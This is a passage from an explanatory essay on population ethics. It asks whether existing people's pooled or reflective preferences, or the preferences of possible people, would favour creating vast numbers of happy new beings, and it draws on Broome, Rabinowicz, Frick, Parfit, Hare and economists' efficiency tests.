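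This result depends on exactly what a person wants. Forethought concedes that in the fixed-share case she cares about how much she herself gives, so the shared good is no longer really a public good. Suppose instead that she cares about the total given, that her satisfaction is still logarithmic in it, and that she still wants things for herself 19 times as strongly. Then 10 billion people with $10,000 each would give about $526 in total if they acted separately, and $5 trillion if they pooled. Pooling greatly increases spending on newcomers if people want newcomers to exist, but not if they care only about their own contributions.

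Forethought leans towards linear preferences for the far future, partly because linear wants determine most of a person's spending once she is very rich, as Farah's did. People whose wants all have diminishing returns would also be less willing to take risks for distant resources, and would probably sell most of them to people with linear wants. Those sales would help new beings only if the buyers want them to exist.

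### Why contracts break down

People would gain from a contract to pool their resources. Forethought was at first optimistic that they would sign one, because advanced AI could make it easier to strike deals and enforce promises, but came to think that free riding is surprisingly hard to avoid.

An assurance contract commits each signatory to pay only if enough others sign too. If it requires everyone's signature, one confused or stubborn person can block it. A contract that requires only 90 per cent of signatures is less fragile, but gives each person a reason to hope the others will reach the threshold without her.

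Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves. If at least 900 sign a contract, each signatory pays a dollar. With exactly 900 signatories, each of the 1,000 people gets $9 worth of satisfaction, so signatories gain a net $8 and everyone else gains $9. In equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, which makes signing and refusing equally good for her. The contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

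At any given strength of wish, the contract is more likely to succeed in a larger population, because each person gets more for her dollar. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 per cent, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though success would give each signatory $900 worth of satisfaction for $1.

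A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each person is 90 per cent likely to sign, and the contract requires exactly the expected number of signatures. Any one person then has at most about a 1 in 7,500 chance of making the difference with her signature. That chance of gaining $900 is worth at most about 12 cents to her, while she has about an even chance of paying a dollar for a contract that would have succeeded without her.

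Other designs have similar problems. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small sum if the deal fails, but free riders hope it will succeed. Quadratic funding matches people's donations, but someone has to supply the matching money. Saijo and Yamato (2010) proved that, for certain mechanisms used only once, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has looked less closely at mechanisms with repeated rounds, where people can see who paid last time, and thinks one of these might work.

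Technology could also create new ways to free ride. If people could edit their own preferences, someone who expected a deal could stop caring about newcomers before anyone offered it. The deal's designer would then have no reason to ask her to contribute. Everyone who cared would have the same incentive, so the deal might never happen. The designer could prevent this by promising in advance to ask everyone who had ever cared about newcomers, but then people would race to edit themselves before the promise.

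Social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, too few for most moral public goods. Forethought therefore relies mainly on taxation. It favours spreading power widely while keeping a government, or a small number of governments, that can tax people and fund the shared goods they vote for.

A tax raises total spending only if it is larger than what donors were already giving. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr 1982) showed that donors respond to a small tax-funded transfer to the poor by cutting their own gifts by the same amount, so the poor gain nothing until private giving has fallen to zero. In Forethought's main example, nobody gives anything before the tax, so every dollar of tax adds to total spending.

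The tax also falls on people who don't share the wish. Suppose 6 billion of the 10 billion people want the shared good, and the other 4 billion don't care about it. The majority votes to tax everybody $9,900. Total satisfaction rises from 2.6 trillion to about 3.1 trillion, but the satisfaction of each of the 4 billion falls from 260 to 10. If the 4 billion instead dislike the shared good as strongly as the majority like it, the total falls to about 1.1 trillion. The existing-people standard would then favour leaving everyone to buy copies. This could happen with digital minds, since many people want a ban on creating any that can feel.

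Forethought also considers cooperation without contracts or taxes. In a very large universe, many distant civilisations may reason much as we do. Under evidential decision theory, we should choose the act that would be the best news, and if we fund the shared good, that is evidence that they do too. Free riding stops being attractive because keeping our money is evidence that they keep theirs, and even a world dictator could have a reason to contribute. This argument depends on a disputed theory of choice and on how closely those civilisations' decisions match ours, which Forethought's authors disagree about.

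### What the pooled money would buy

The shared good in the model could be anything enough people want, even something a totalist finds worthless. Suppose that copies of existing people produce a tenth as much value per dollar as the best possible new beings, and that other human-like minds produce a fifth. If we ignore basics, the fractions of the best feasible future are as follows.

| Main use of the money | Share of resources | Value per dollar | Fraction achieved |
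|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, without pooling | 96% | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| Best possible newcomers | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Human-like minds | 99% | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| Nature reserves | 99% | 0 | 0 |

On totalism, even selfish spending on copies of oneself has some value. Pooling closes nearly all of the shortfall if people want the newcomers a totalist would choose. It closes only part of the shortfall if they want minds like their own, and it makes matters worse if they want to leave the galaxies untouched. Forethought mentions these last two possibilities, along with people pooling their money to punish wrongdoers excessively. It doesn't expect such bad outcomes to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. But it warns that a group with a shared goal may be easier to threaten, because an enemy can threaten every member with one thing they all dislike.

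People may also prefer to pool with a smaller group. Forethought imagines nationalists who value a benefit to their nation at a hundredth of what they value copies, and the shared good at a ten-thousandth. If a billion of them each give a dollar to the nation, each values the result 10 million times as much as a dollar spent on copies. If all 10 billion people each give a dollar to the shared good, a nationalist values the result only a million times as much as a dollar spent on copies, so the nationalists prefer their own project. A totalist would mind if they used it to fill a galaxy with flags, but needn't if they filled it with happy compatriots.

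Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave people with different moral views each thinking the world is better, and pooling of this kind is one form of such exchange. It requires some overlap in what people want for its own sake, because otherwise they would have nothing to pool for. The overlap must also be incomplete, since people whose values agreed completely would fund the same things without any deal.

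Today's broad agreement is weak evidence of such overlap. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different worldviews all favour health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. In world S everyone already has as much of them as they want. The 10 billion people there would have to pool their resources for something else, which need not be creating new beings.

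## Would existing people want more beings after reflection?

Pooling only multiplies the wishes people already have, whereas reflection might change them. Someone who is now indifferent to a distant galaxy full of happy beings might want it to exist after learning what their lives would be like, or after noticing that her other views commit her to wanting it. A standard that used idealised preferences could then rank world L, with its trillion newcomers, above world S without counting the newcomers' own preferences.

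Reflection would close the shortfall only if people came to want newcomers for the newcomers' own sake and kept wanting more as the numbers grew. These people would also have to control most of the resources. If they owned 10 per cent of the galaxies, and everyone else's galaxies produced nothing a totalist values, the future would achieve at most 10 per cent of the possible value.

Some philosophers think consistency alone should lead existing people to want more beings. That would be a powerful result, because almost any account of careful reflection includes removing contradictions.

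### Two ways to create Bob

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *It's Good To Create Happy People*, compares a button that creates Bob at wellbeing level 10 with one that creates him at level 100. Neither affects anyone else. If creating a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds must be equally good, although Bob is much better off in one and nobody is worse off. Broome pointed out this contradiction, which also arose for L and L-plus.

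Bentham's Bulldog adds a version with an existing person, Joe. If creating Bob at 100 is neutral, raising Joe's wellbeing by half a point should be better. Raising Joe's wellbeing by a full point and creating Bob at 10 should be better still, because Joe gains more and creating Bob is neutral. But creating Bob at 100 is clearly better than that, since Bob would be 90 points better off and Joe only one point worse off. The three options form a circle, each better than the one before.

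Broome concludes that at most one level of wellbeing is neutral. His own theory is a critical-level view, though he thinks the exact level is vague. Someone who accepted this view would want newcomers whose lives were clearly above that level.

How much this helps L depends on where the neutral level is. Antifrustrationism also has only one neutral level, at a life with no unmet wants, and it is consistent about Bob. Creating him at 100 is better than creating him at 10 because it does less harm. So consistency can force a person to give up neutrality about a range of lives, but she needs some further reason to think that ordinary happy lives make the world better.

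### Being glad to be alive

One such reason comes from how people feel about their own lives. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, Joe Carlsmith recalls friends, dogs, oceans, and a curb where he used to sit after school, and calls the chance to have been alive among them "incredibly precious".

This feeling leads to an argument from gratitude. Suppose Farah learns that a stranger once considered her whole possible life, good and bad, and gave up a free afternoon to bring her into existence. She might well thank him as she would thank someone who saved her life. If she would want others to do that for her, she seems to have a reason to do it for somebody else. The argument appeals to what the life means to the person living it, so it doesn't treat people as containers for wellbeing.

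The usual reply is that the stranger did Farah no favour, because if he had gone for a walk instead, she would never have existed and so would not have been worse off. But similar reasoning would show that bringing a dead person back to life does her no good, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, at least if the dead no longer exist in any sense.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, offers a neater answer. One state can be better for Farah than another only if Farah exists. She does exist, so her life can be better for her than never having existed. If she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. So Farah can be grateful for her existence without anyone having to believe that people who were never born suffered a misfortune.

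Rabinowicz nevertheless defends neutrality, because he thinks a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. Somebody could accept everything Farah feels about her own existence and still not care whether a trillion others come to exist and feel the same. Many people would find that cold, and someone with this view might come to care after reflecting on their own good fortune, but consistency doesn't require them to.

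### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

A defender of neutrality can also avoid the contradiction about Bob by saying that the world without him is incommensurate with both worlds that contain him. Two options are incommensurate, or incomparable, when neither is better than the other and they aren't exactly equal. Careers in law and medicine may be like this. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but usually it doesn't. If the world without Bob is incommensurate with both of the others, nothing follows about how those two compare, so we can still think that Bob at 100 is better than Bob at 10.

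Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy": a change that harms existing people may not count as worse overall if it also adds someone. Rabinowicz illustrates the objection with small worlds where adding someone at any level of wellbeing from 1 to 3 is neutral.

| World | First existing person | Second existing person | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 4 | Does not exist |
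| Added | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Shared | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Shared is better than Added, since the newcomer gains two points and an existing person loses only one. So if Before were better than Shared, it would also be better than Added, and adding the newcomer would not be neutral. If the addition is neutral, then, Before is not better than Shared. Yet going from Before to Shared combines a loss for an existing person with a supposedly neutral addition, and Broome thinks this should make Shared worse than Before.

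Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. It could describe something that makes no difference to the value of the world, which we could ignore when adding up gains and losses, or something that, on its own, makes the world neither better nor worse. He defends only the second meaning, which doesn't imply that we can ignore newcomers when other things change as well.

Broome also objects that incommensurability needs an explanation. It usually arises when different kinds of value clash, such as loyalty to one's country and love of one's family, and nothing like that happens when we add Bob. Rabinowicz explains it by what "better" means. On his account, one world is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Sometimes different preferences are permissible, and then neither world is better.

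In his model, a person may choose any threshold within the neutral range and rank worlds by adding up how far each life is above or below it. With a threshold of 1, Before scores 5 and Shared scores 6. With a threshold of 3, Before scores 1 and Shared scores 0. Both thresholds are permissible, so people may reasonably disagree about the two worlds. (He also allows more cautious preferences, which leave some pairs of worlds unranked.)

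The neutral range affects what people would prefer after reflection. Suppose everyone in L, newcomers included, is at level 80. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 90, someone with a threshold of 20 will prefer L and someone with a threshold of 85 will prefer S. Both could keep these preferences after any amount of reflection without making a mistake. If the range stops at 50, everybody ought to prefer L.

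Greediness becomes more alarming when many people are added. Rabinowicz gives a case in which two people fall from levels 30 and 40 to level 3, while 100 newcomers appear at level 3. With a threshold of 1, the score rises from 68 to 204, and with a threshold of 3 it falls from 64 to 0. So a reflective person may permissibly want a change that makes everyone who already exists far worse off. Rabinowicz points out that Broome's theory has a similar problem, since it makes the value of such changes indeterminate.

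Broome also argues that the edges of the neutral range must be blurry and that the blur would spread until no level was definitely neutral. He assumes that if it is unclear whether A is better than B, it must also be unclear whether B is better than A. Rabinowicz answers with an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good except that one has rhetorical skills the other lacks, and it is unclear whether rhetoric counts towards being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other one isn't.

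Bentham's Bulldog has a different worry. Creating Tim at level 10 may be incommensurate with creating nobody. But if adding happy people were always incommensurate with not adding them, no improvement to Tim's life could make it better to create him, even raising it to level one trillion. This is very odd. A slightly better salary may not settle the choice between law and medicine, but a law job that was a trillion times better would.

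Rabinowicz can avoid this by putting an upper limit on the neutral range, and he allows that very happy newcomers might make the world better. But this is a large concession, because if engineers could make digital minds far happier than any human, those minds might well be above the limit. If they were, his model would imply that everyone ought to want them, and that enough of them would outweigh any loss to existing people.

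### Reasons that depend on someone's existence

Frick (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* by asking what reasons we have before asking which worlds are better. We shouldn't make a promise we can't keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but owning a mask is not in itself a reason to climb.

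Frick thinks our reasons to benefit people have the same structure. The most basic is a reason to ensure that anyone we create has a life worth living. We can comply by creating someone who has a good life or by creating nobody. If the only person I could create would be miserable, I can comply only by creating nobody.

Frick supports this by arguing that people's wellbeing matters because people matter, and that a person matters because of properties she has, such as being able to have reasons and choose ends. Somebody who never exists has no properties, so her missing happiness, unlike a real person's, is not a moral concern. He compares wellbeing with justice. If justice were something to promote, like factory output, we would have a reason to create more people just so that they could treat each other justly, which seems absurd.

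In Frick's view, whether one outcome is better than another depends on what reasons we have. He thinks we have no reason to create the trillion newcomers for the sake of their happiness, so their happiness doesn't make L better than S.

Several critics attack the step from caring about people to caring only about people who exist. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick confuses whether a reason is about a particular individual, rather than about the state of the world, with whether it depends on that individual's existence. The stranger who created Farah after looking through her life seems to have acted for her sake, although she didn't exist yet. Aaron (2022) also denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we should act for people's sake, and argues that the proposed analogies to the asymmetry fail. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation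 Asymmetry*, also criticize Frick's account but find it more plausible than its predecessors.

Frick doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument against people who think that creating happy lives is good. He doesn't need one under the idealised standard, because if a well-informed and consistent person could end up agreeing with him, reflection doesn't have to lead her to L.

### Doing without a complete ranking

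Another response is to question why population ethics should rank every possible world. In most of ethics, the people whose interests count exist whatever we do. When we decide whom to create, those interests depend on our decision, so the principle that we should respect other people's interests may not fully determine what we should do. It would rule out creating beings who will wish they had never existed, and giving a new being a mediocre life if we could easily give her a better one. It might leave open whether to create anyone, as many people think it does for would-be parents.

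On this view, the wish for a galaxy full of happy beings is a personal ideal. Some people will adopt it after reflection. Others will devote themselves to their families or a religion instead, and they won't be overlooking any moral fact. Thornley describes a more formal view, developed by Ralf Bader, that leaves a similar gap because it ranks populations of the same size by their total wellbeing but treats populations of different sizes as incomparable.

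Bentham's Bulldog objects that on views like these, whether a choice is permissible depends on options we don't take. If we can create Bob at level 5 or create nobody, either is permissible. If we can also create him at level 10, creating him at 5 becomes wrong, though creating nobody is still permissible. But ordinary morality sometimes works this way. You may be allowed to stay out of a burning building, or to suffer serious burns to save one child inside. If you could save two children and suffer the same burns, it would be wrong to go in and save only one, though you would still be allowed to stay out. Frick also rejects a version of the principle that unchosen options are irrelevant.

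### What person-affecting views cost

Anyone who stops at one of these positions must also accept its other implications, and Thornley thinks those implications are reason to return to totalism or something like it. Suppose everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless I scratch my finger, which hurts a little. If we consider only people's welfare, hard person-affecting views imply that I must not scratch it, however many wonderful lives are at stake, while soft views imply that I don't have to.

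The obvious defence is that welfare is not the only consideration. Frick argues that the asymmetry is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, and devotes a section to the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake. That concern would explain why I should scratch my finger, but S can satisfy it just as well as L can.

Choices between different possible people also cause trouble. The views Thornley calls "wide" handle these choices by pairing people across outcomes. When we choose between creating Healthy, at level 100, and Unhealthy, at level 1, we treat the two as counterparts and compare them as if they were one person. This gives the right answer, that we should create Healthy, but it fits poorly with the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

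Asymmetric views, which count the bad lives of newcomers but not the good ones, need a justification for the difference. Frick and Pummer each propose one. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel uses the badness of early death, and the idea that some things are good for a person only on a condition, to explain how a miserable existence could be worse for someone than not existing although a happy one is not better. Aaron (2023) rejects Frick's theory, but in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* he tries to explain both the asymmetry and our preference for Healthy with a single theory.

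Thornley's own argument is about a person who splits in two. Anna could live an ordinary life at level 80. Or she could live for a period at level 70, after which surgeons would put half of her brain into each of two replicas of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would have all her memories and live at level 100. The case raises the question of whether Lefty and Righty are new people.

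If they are, a hard view tells us not to split Anna, although splitting seems better for her and gives two others wonderful lives. If they aren't, we should care about creating them just as much as we care about Anna. Then, if we add up wellbeing in the usual way, we should split everyone on Earth into so many people that each has a life barely worth living, as long as total wellbeing increases. That is about as repugnant as what totalism implies about creating new people.

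A defender of a person-affecting view can blame the problem on aggregation. But someone who rejects aggregation, or the rule that we must always do what is best, could soften totalism in the same way. She would then have less need for a person-affecting view, unless she adopted it because she found neutrality about creating happy beings compelling in itself. Splitting would be routine for software minds, so people who want copies of themselves would have to decide whether each copy counts as a new being.

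### Would reflection lead to the same place?

If consistency permits several positions, the result of applying an idealised standard depends on what people would actually conclude after reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator probably would, given good conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, whether or not there is a correct view.

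Suppose moral realism is true, so that some moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. The correct view would probably seem strange to most people, so what it requires may be very different from what people want. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs always motivate. If they do, people may avoid learning anything that would move them to act against their own interests, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Otherwise, people may accept the truth and act as before.

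People's tendency to avoid the truth is less of a problem for an idealised standard than for actual politics, because the idealised person has full information by definition. The gap between belief and motivation is a problem for both. A preference-based standard depends on what people would want, and a fully informed person might sincerely believe that L is better without wanting it.

Suppose there are no objective moral facts, and "better" means roughly "what I would prefer after idealised reflection". The gap between morality and motivation shrinks, but people have much less reason to agree. An objectively correct method of reflection would lead them to agree, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who doubts objective moral facts has little reason to believe in such a method. If each person uses the method she prefers, people will differ over which intuitions to keep, how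 much simplicity matters, and how far from their present views they are willing to go.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians, and so cared only about pleasure and suffering, might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If so, each would think the other's ideal future wasted most of its potential.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people have hardly started to reflect, so their agreement today is weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Technology could widen the gap. Some people might stay human, others might upload themselves and modify their own minds, and each might rely on AI advisers with different training. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such advisers to reason about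 ethics better than any human and to correct many factual errors and bad inferences, but they don't expect this to make people agree when their starting points and methods differ.

Correcting factual errors would probably still make people more favourable to creating new beings. Some people in the surveys worried about overcrowding even after researchers told them there would be none, and fear of dangerous AI explains part of the hostility to digital minds. An idealised person would set aside any of these worries that were mistaken. She would also vividly understand what the new beings' lives were like, as the argument from gratitude requires.

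The shortfall can also shrink without complete agreement. Suppose ten equally rich groups all come to want as many happy newcomers as possible, but each thinks the other groups' favourite minds are worth only a tenth as much per galaxy as its own. By each group's standards, the future achieves 19 per cent of the possible value (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1). That is a bad result for anyone hoping for the best feasible future, but far better than S, which achieves almost nothing on a totalist view.

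Weights based on resources could shift over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, and may have more children, so people with their values could gradually control more of the world's wealth. But a patient investor might be saving for her own very long life or for a misguided ideology, and the most important decisions might come before patient savers have gained much wealth.

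### Whose preferences are they by then?

If a standard ranks L first because people would want it after reflection, even though most of them say they don't want it, the standard needs some basis for claiming to follow their preferences. That claim is strong when reflection only removes mistakes. If Farah opposes creating newcomers because she wrongly thinks they will take her house, ignoring her opposition seems fair to her. The claim is much weaker when she has the facts right and her idealised self has different values.

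Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would no longer see why his partner should matter more than anyone else, and would spend the money differently. Few people would change the present for that reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find such an idealised self undesirably alien, or would dismiss the whole idea of reflecting on what is good. It might not help for the idealised self to explain its reasons, which they compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

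One way to keep the standard tied to Farah is to let her choose how her preferences are idealised. If she wants to defer to what she would think after a thousand years, following that judgement respects a preference she has now. But she might choose a kind of reflection in which she never questions her religion, or her view that biological humans come first, and many people would probably do the same. Her chosen stopping point would then set the standard, and that point could easily be S.

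Alternatively, a philosopher could choose the method for everyone. He could choose one that reliably leads to L, perhaps by requiring people to give equal weight to the interests of everyone they could create. But the requirement would then produce the result, and he could have argued for totalism directly. A drug that made everybody crave a trillion newcomers would also put L first, but nobody would say that this was what people had really wanted. Reflection differs from the drug because people could recognise the result as their own, and a method chosen because it leads to L gives them no assurance of that.

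## Can the wishes of beings not yet created be counted?

Reflection may change what existing people want, but theirs are still the only wishes that count. If each of the trillion newcomers in world L would be glad to be alive, it seems more natural to count that gladness directly than to hope that existing people will come to want it for them. But the newcomers have no wishes until someone creates them, and we want to use the standard to decide whether to create them.

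### Wants made to order

The simplest extension counts every satisfied preference of everyone who ever exists. If everyone's preferences are equally numerous and strong, it implies, as totalism does, that S is worth about 1 per cent as much as L. People who followed this standard would create the newcomers and keep creating more for as long as resources lasted.

They would also have a reason to choose newcomers whose wants are strong and take few resources to satisfy, like Shulman and Bostrom's mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Suppose a human-like newcomer has wants with a combined strength of 1,000 and needs 1,000 units of resources, while engineers can build a mind with a single want of the same strength that needs only one unit. The second mind yields a thousand times as much satisfaction per unit of resources. Changing the scale doesn't help much, because if every mind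 counted equally, however many wants it had, the best policy would be to build the qualifying minds that needed the fewest resources.

It isn't obvious which systems have preferences that count. Tomasik is willing to give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees an extremely tiny weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. But someone with a galaxy's worth of material could build far more than ten million thermostats, so even tiny weights could add up. He allows that we could require a minimum of thoughts, feelings and memories before a system's preferences count at all. Some such requirement seems unavoidable. As the pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) notes, if we identify preferences purely from behaviour, every physical system has some, and a system at rest seems to have satisfied them.

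The problem remains when the wants clearly belong to a person. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines giving you an injection that makes you dependent on a drug. Every day then begins with an intense craving for another dose. The craving is neither pleasant nor painful at first, and it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour, but he will give you ample supplies, so you can always satisfy it in time. The doses have no other effect on your day.

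Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. Suppose he injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning wanting another dose, which he supplies. If each of these desires has a strength of 10 and you live another 40 years, you satisfy about 14,600 of them, for a total of 146,000. Even if we subtract 1 every day for your unmet wish not to be an addict, the injection leaves you 131,400 ahead. Parfit finds it implausible that he has done you any good, and it is hard to disagree.

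One repair is to ignore desires that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this fails for pain. Someone in agony has an intense desire for it to end, and would much prefer not to have this desire. If we ignored that desire, we would have to say that great pain can't be bad for her.

He thinks it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to stop being one. You already took the morning cravings into account in forming these preferences, so the cravings don't count again.

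The same idea explains why a very long, dull life needn't be better than a short, wonderful one. If an excellent year is worth 100 points and a barely worthwhile year is worth 1, a summative theory ranks the dull life above 50 excellent years once it lasts more than 5,000 years. Parfit thinks he would globally prefer the 50 years whichever life he led. But this defence works only within a life, because nobody lives a whole collection of lives and can compare it with a smaller one. A standard that adds up different people's global preferences can therefore still favour a vast number of lives that their owners find just acceptable.

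Global preferences settle the addict's case because you had a view about addiction before the injection and would keep it afterwards, but a newly created being has no earlier view. If satisfying morning cravings no longer counted, engineers could instead give each new being one strong preference about its life as a whole, to live exactly the life they had planned for it. Parfit's account may not rule this out. He says we should consider the preferences a person would have in each of the alternatives open to her, and give more weight to the stronger ones. If the drug also made you passionately glad to be an addict, and your earlier reluctance was mild, his account would seem to favour the injection.

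Another theory Parfit discusses counts only desires about one's own life, which would at least exclude the wish for fourteen stars. Rewording it as a wish to live under fourteen stars shouldn't make it count. Parfit describes an exile who wants "to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well", and says this isn't really a desire about the exile's own life. But a wish to live quietly in a warehouse clearly is about one's own life, so it would still count.

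### Being glad to have been conceived

Most people are glad to have been born, which is a global preference that nobody engineered. Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, applies to conception and birth the principle that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. If I'm glad that my parents conceived me, then, other things equal, I should do the same for someone who would be equally glad. The argument from gratitude, in which a stranger gave up an afternoon so that Farah could exist, is closely related.

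Hare's standard counts the preferences of possible people. In *Essays on Bioethics* (1996), he argues that we can harm possible people by preventing them from becoming actual. This leads him to a fairly liberal view of abortion rather than strict opposition, because ending one pregnancy can make room for another child.

Hare considers a couple expecting a baby who will probably be severely disabled. If they end the pregnancy, they have, say, an 80 per cent chance of later having a healthy son, Andrew. If they continue, the mother won't be able to have more children, so Andrew will never exist. Hare weighs the interests of both possible people. If Andrew's life would be worth 50 to him and the other child's life would be worth 30 to her, an 80 per cent chance of Andrew's life is worth 40. That is more than 30, so the couple should end the pregnancy.

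Counting the preferences of possible people has a technical advantage. The same people are possible whatever we do, so the group stays fixed when we compare S and L, and L comes out better because its additional people would be glad to exist. The disadvantage is that there is no end of possible people. On Hare's view, a couple with two children have harmed each of the countless others they declined to create. Since nobody can create everyone, we would have to choose the set of people with the greatest total of satisfied preferences, which is totalism about preference satisfaction.

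niplav gives another case of engineered wants, in which we select embryos for a strong wish to have been born. If possible people's preferences count, we should grow the population as fast as we can and fill it with people like this. niplav guesses that they wouldn't be much happier than we are, since selecting hard for one trait usually means losing some of the others. And if they needn't be human, the beings that most strongly prefer to exist might resemble webs of diamond the size of bacteria.

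Wanting a life one doesn't enjoy isn't always a mistake, as a committed preference theorist could point out. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to confused euphoria, and Parfit mentions him as someone whose life went better because it went as he preferred. But Freud's preference came out of the rest of his life. We have much less reason to satisfy a wish that engineers installed because it scores well on their standard.

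### Existing and never existing

Narveson (1967) rejected a duty to possible people. He argued that such a duty must arise on someone's account, and that we should be able to say whose happiness is in question. If we don't create a person, there is nobody whose happiness it could be, and we have "no moral material to work on".

The dispute is about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Suppose Ann would have a good life if somebody created her. Philosophers have taken at least four positions on her case.

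| Position | If Ann exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can make the comparison | Her life is neither better nor worse for her than never existing | Nothing is good or bad for her |
| Good, but not better (Parfit) | Her life is good for her | Nothing is good or bad for her |
| Better, but only if she exists (Rabinowicz) | Her life is better for her than never existing | Nothing is worse for her |
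| Better either way (Hare) | Her life is better for her than never existing | She has suffered a harm |

If one outcome is better for someone than another, the other is normally worse for her, whichever she gets. So if existing is better for Ann than never existing, never existing should be worse for her, even in a world without her. But most people find it absurd that someone could be badly off by never existing. To avoid that conclusion, one must deny either that existing is better for Ann or that the comparison still holds when she doesn't exist.

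Parfit (1984) takes a middle course in another appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Causing Ann to exist can be good for her, and so benefit her, although it isn't better for her than not existing would have been. On this view, her parents can truthfully say that they gave her something, and no one has to feel sorry for the children they didn't have.

The dispute matters less for a preference-based standard than it may seem. Ann, once alive, can prefer the world in which she exists to the one in which she doesn't, much as a mother can prefer a future in which she dies and her child survives. We can recognise that preference without a theory of what non-existence is like for her. The disagreement is over whether to count it if we don't create her, since nobody would then have it. Hare counts it, and Narveson and the antifrustrationists don't.

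### An efficiency test for changing populations

Economists have met the same problem in assessing policies that affect how many children people have. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This test assumes the same people exist whatever happens, so it can't assess such policies. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) proposes two replacements that differ in how they treat people who are never born.

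An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative is better for at least one person alive in both outcomes and worse for none of them. P-efficiency applies the same test to all potential people, including the unborn, which requires choosing a level of utility for never being born.

Suppose creating Ann would make the people already here worse off by 5 and give her a life worth 50. In a second version, she would be miserable, at −50, but creating her would make the others better off by 5. In the last column, the unborn have lower utility than anyone alive, as economists sometimes assume.

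| Choice | A-efficiency | P-efficiency, with the unborn at 0 | P-efficiency, with the unborn below everyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| S or L | Neither dominates | L dominates | L dominates |
| Happy Ann, who costs others 5 | Not creating her dominates | Neither dominates | Neither dominates |
| Miserable Ann, who brings others 5 | Creating her dominates | Neither dominates | Creating her dominates |

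P-efficiency favours L over S only because adding the trillion newcomers makes nobody worse off. If L made one existing person a cent poorer, neither world would dominate the other, however happy the newcomers were, because the test never weighs one person's gain against another's loss. The assumption in the last column is reasonable in a model where everyone has a decent life, but indefensible when someone doesn't, since it treats Ann's miserable life as better than never having been born.

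A-efficiency is close to the existing-people standard. If existing people want children, their gain from having them counts, but the children's own gain doesn't. It also has a formal defect, which appears when we compare three futures in which the parents are equally well off and a different two of three possible children are born.

| Future | Iris | Jonas | Kofi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | Not born |
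| Blue | Not born | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | Not born | 2 |

Jonas is the only child who lives in both Red and Blue, and he is better off in Blue, so Blue dominates Red. In the same way, Green dominates Blue because of Kofi, and Red dominates Green because of Iris. If these are the only feasible futures, none of them is A-efficient. P-efficiency avoids this circle by giving each child a utility in every future, but this requires deciding what utility to assign to never being born.

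### Whoever turns out to be actual

Actualism counts everyone who actually exists at some time, past, present or future. It includes people who will be born next year but not those who never will be. This may seem more sensible than counting every possible person or only the people alive today. As we have seen, it makes L look better if we have brought about L, but no better if we have brought about S. Ann's case shows how this happens.

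If we create happy Ann, she is actual, so we count her 50 along with the others' loss of 5, and creating her was better by 45. If we don't create her, only the others are actual. Creating her would have made them worse off by 5, so we were right not to.

Suppose that only the wishes of actual beings count. If we create miserable Ann, she is actual, and her −50 outweighs the others' gain of 5, so we should not have created her. If we don't create her, only the others are actual, and they have missed out on 5 with nothing to outweigh it, so we should have created her.

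| Ann's life | If we create her | If we don't create her |
|---|---|---|
| Happy (+50, others −5) | Creating her was better by 45 | Not creating her was better by 5 |
| Miserable (−50, others +5) | Not creating her would have been better by 45 | Creating her would have been better by 5 |

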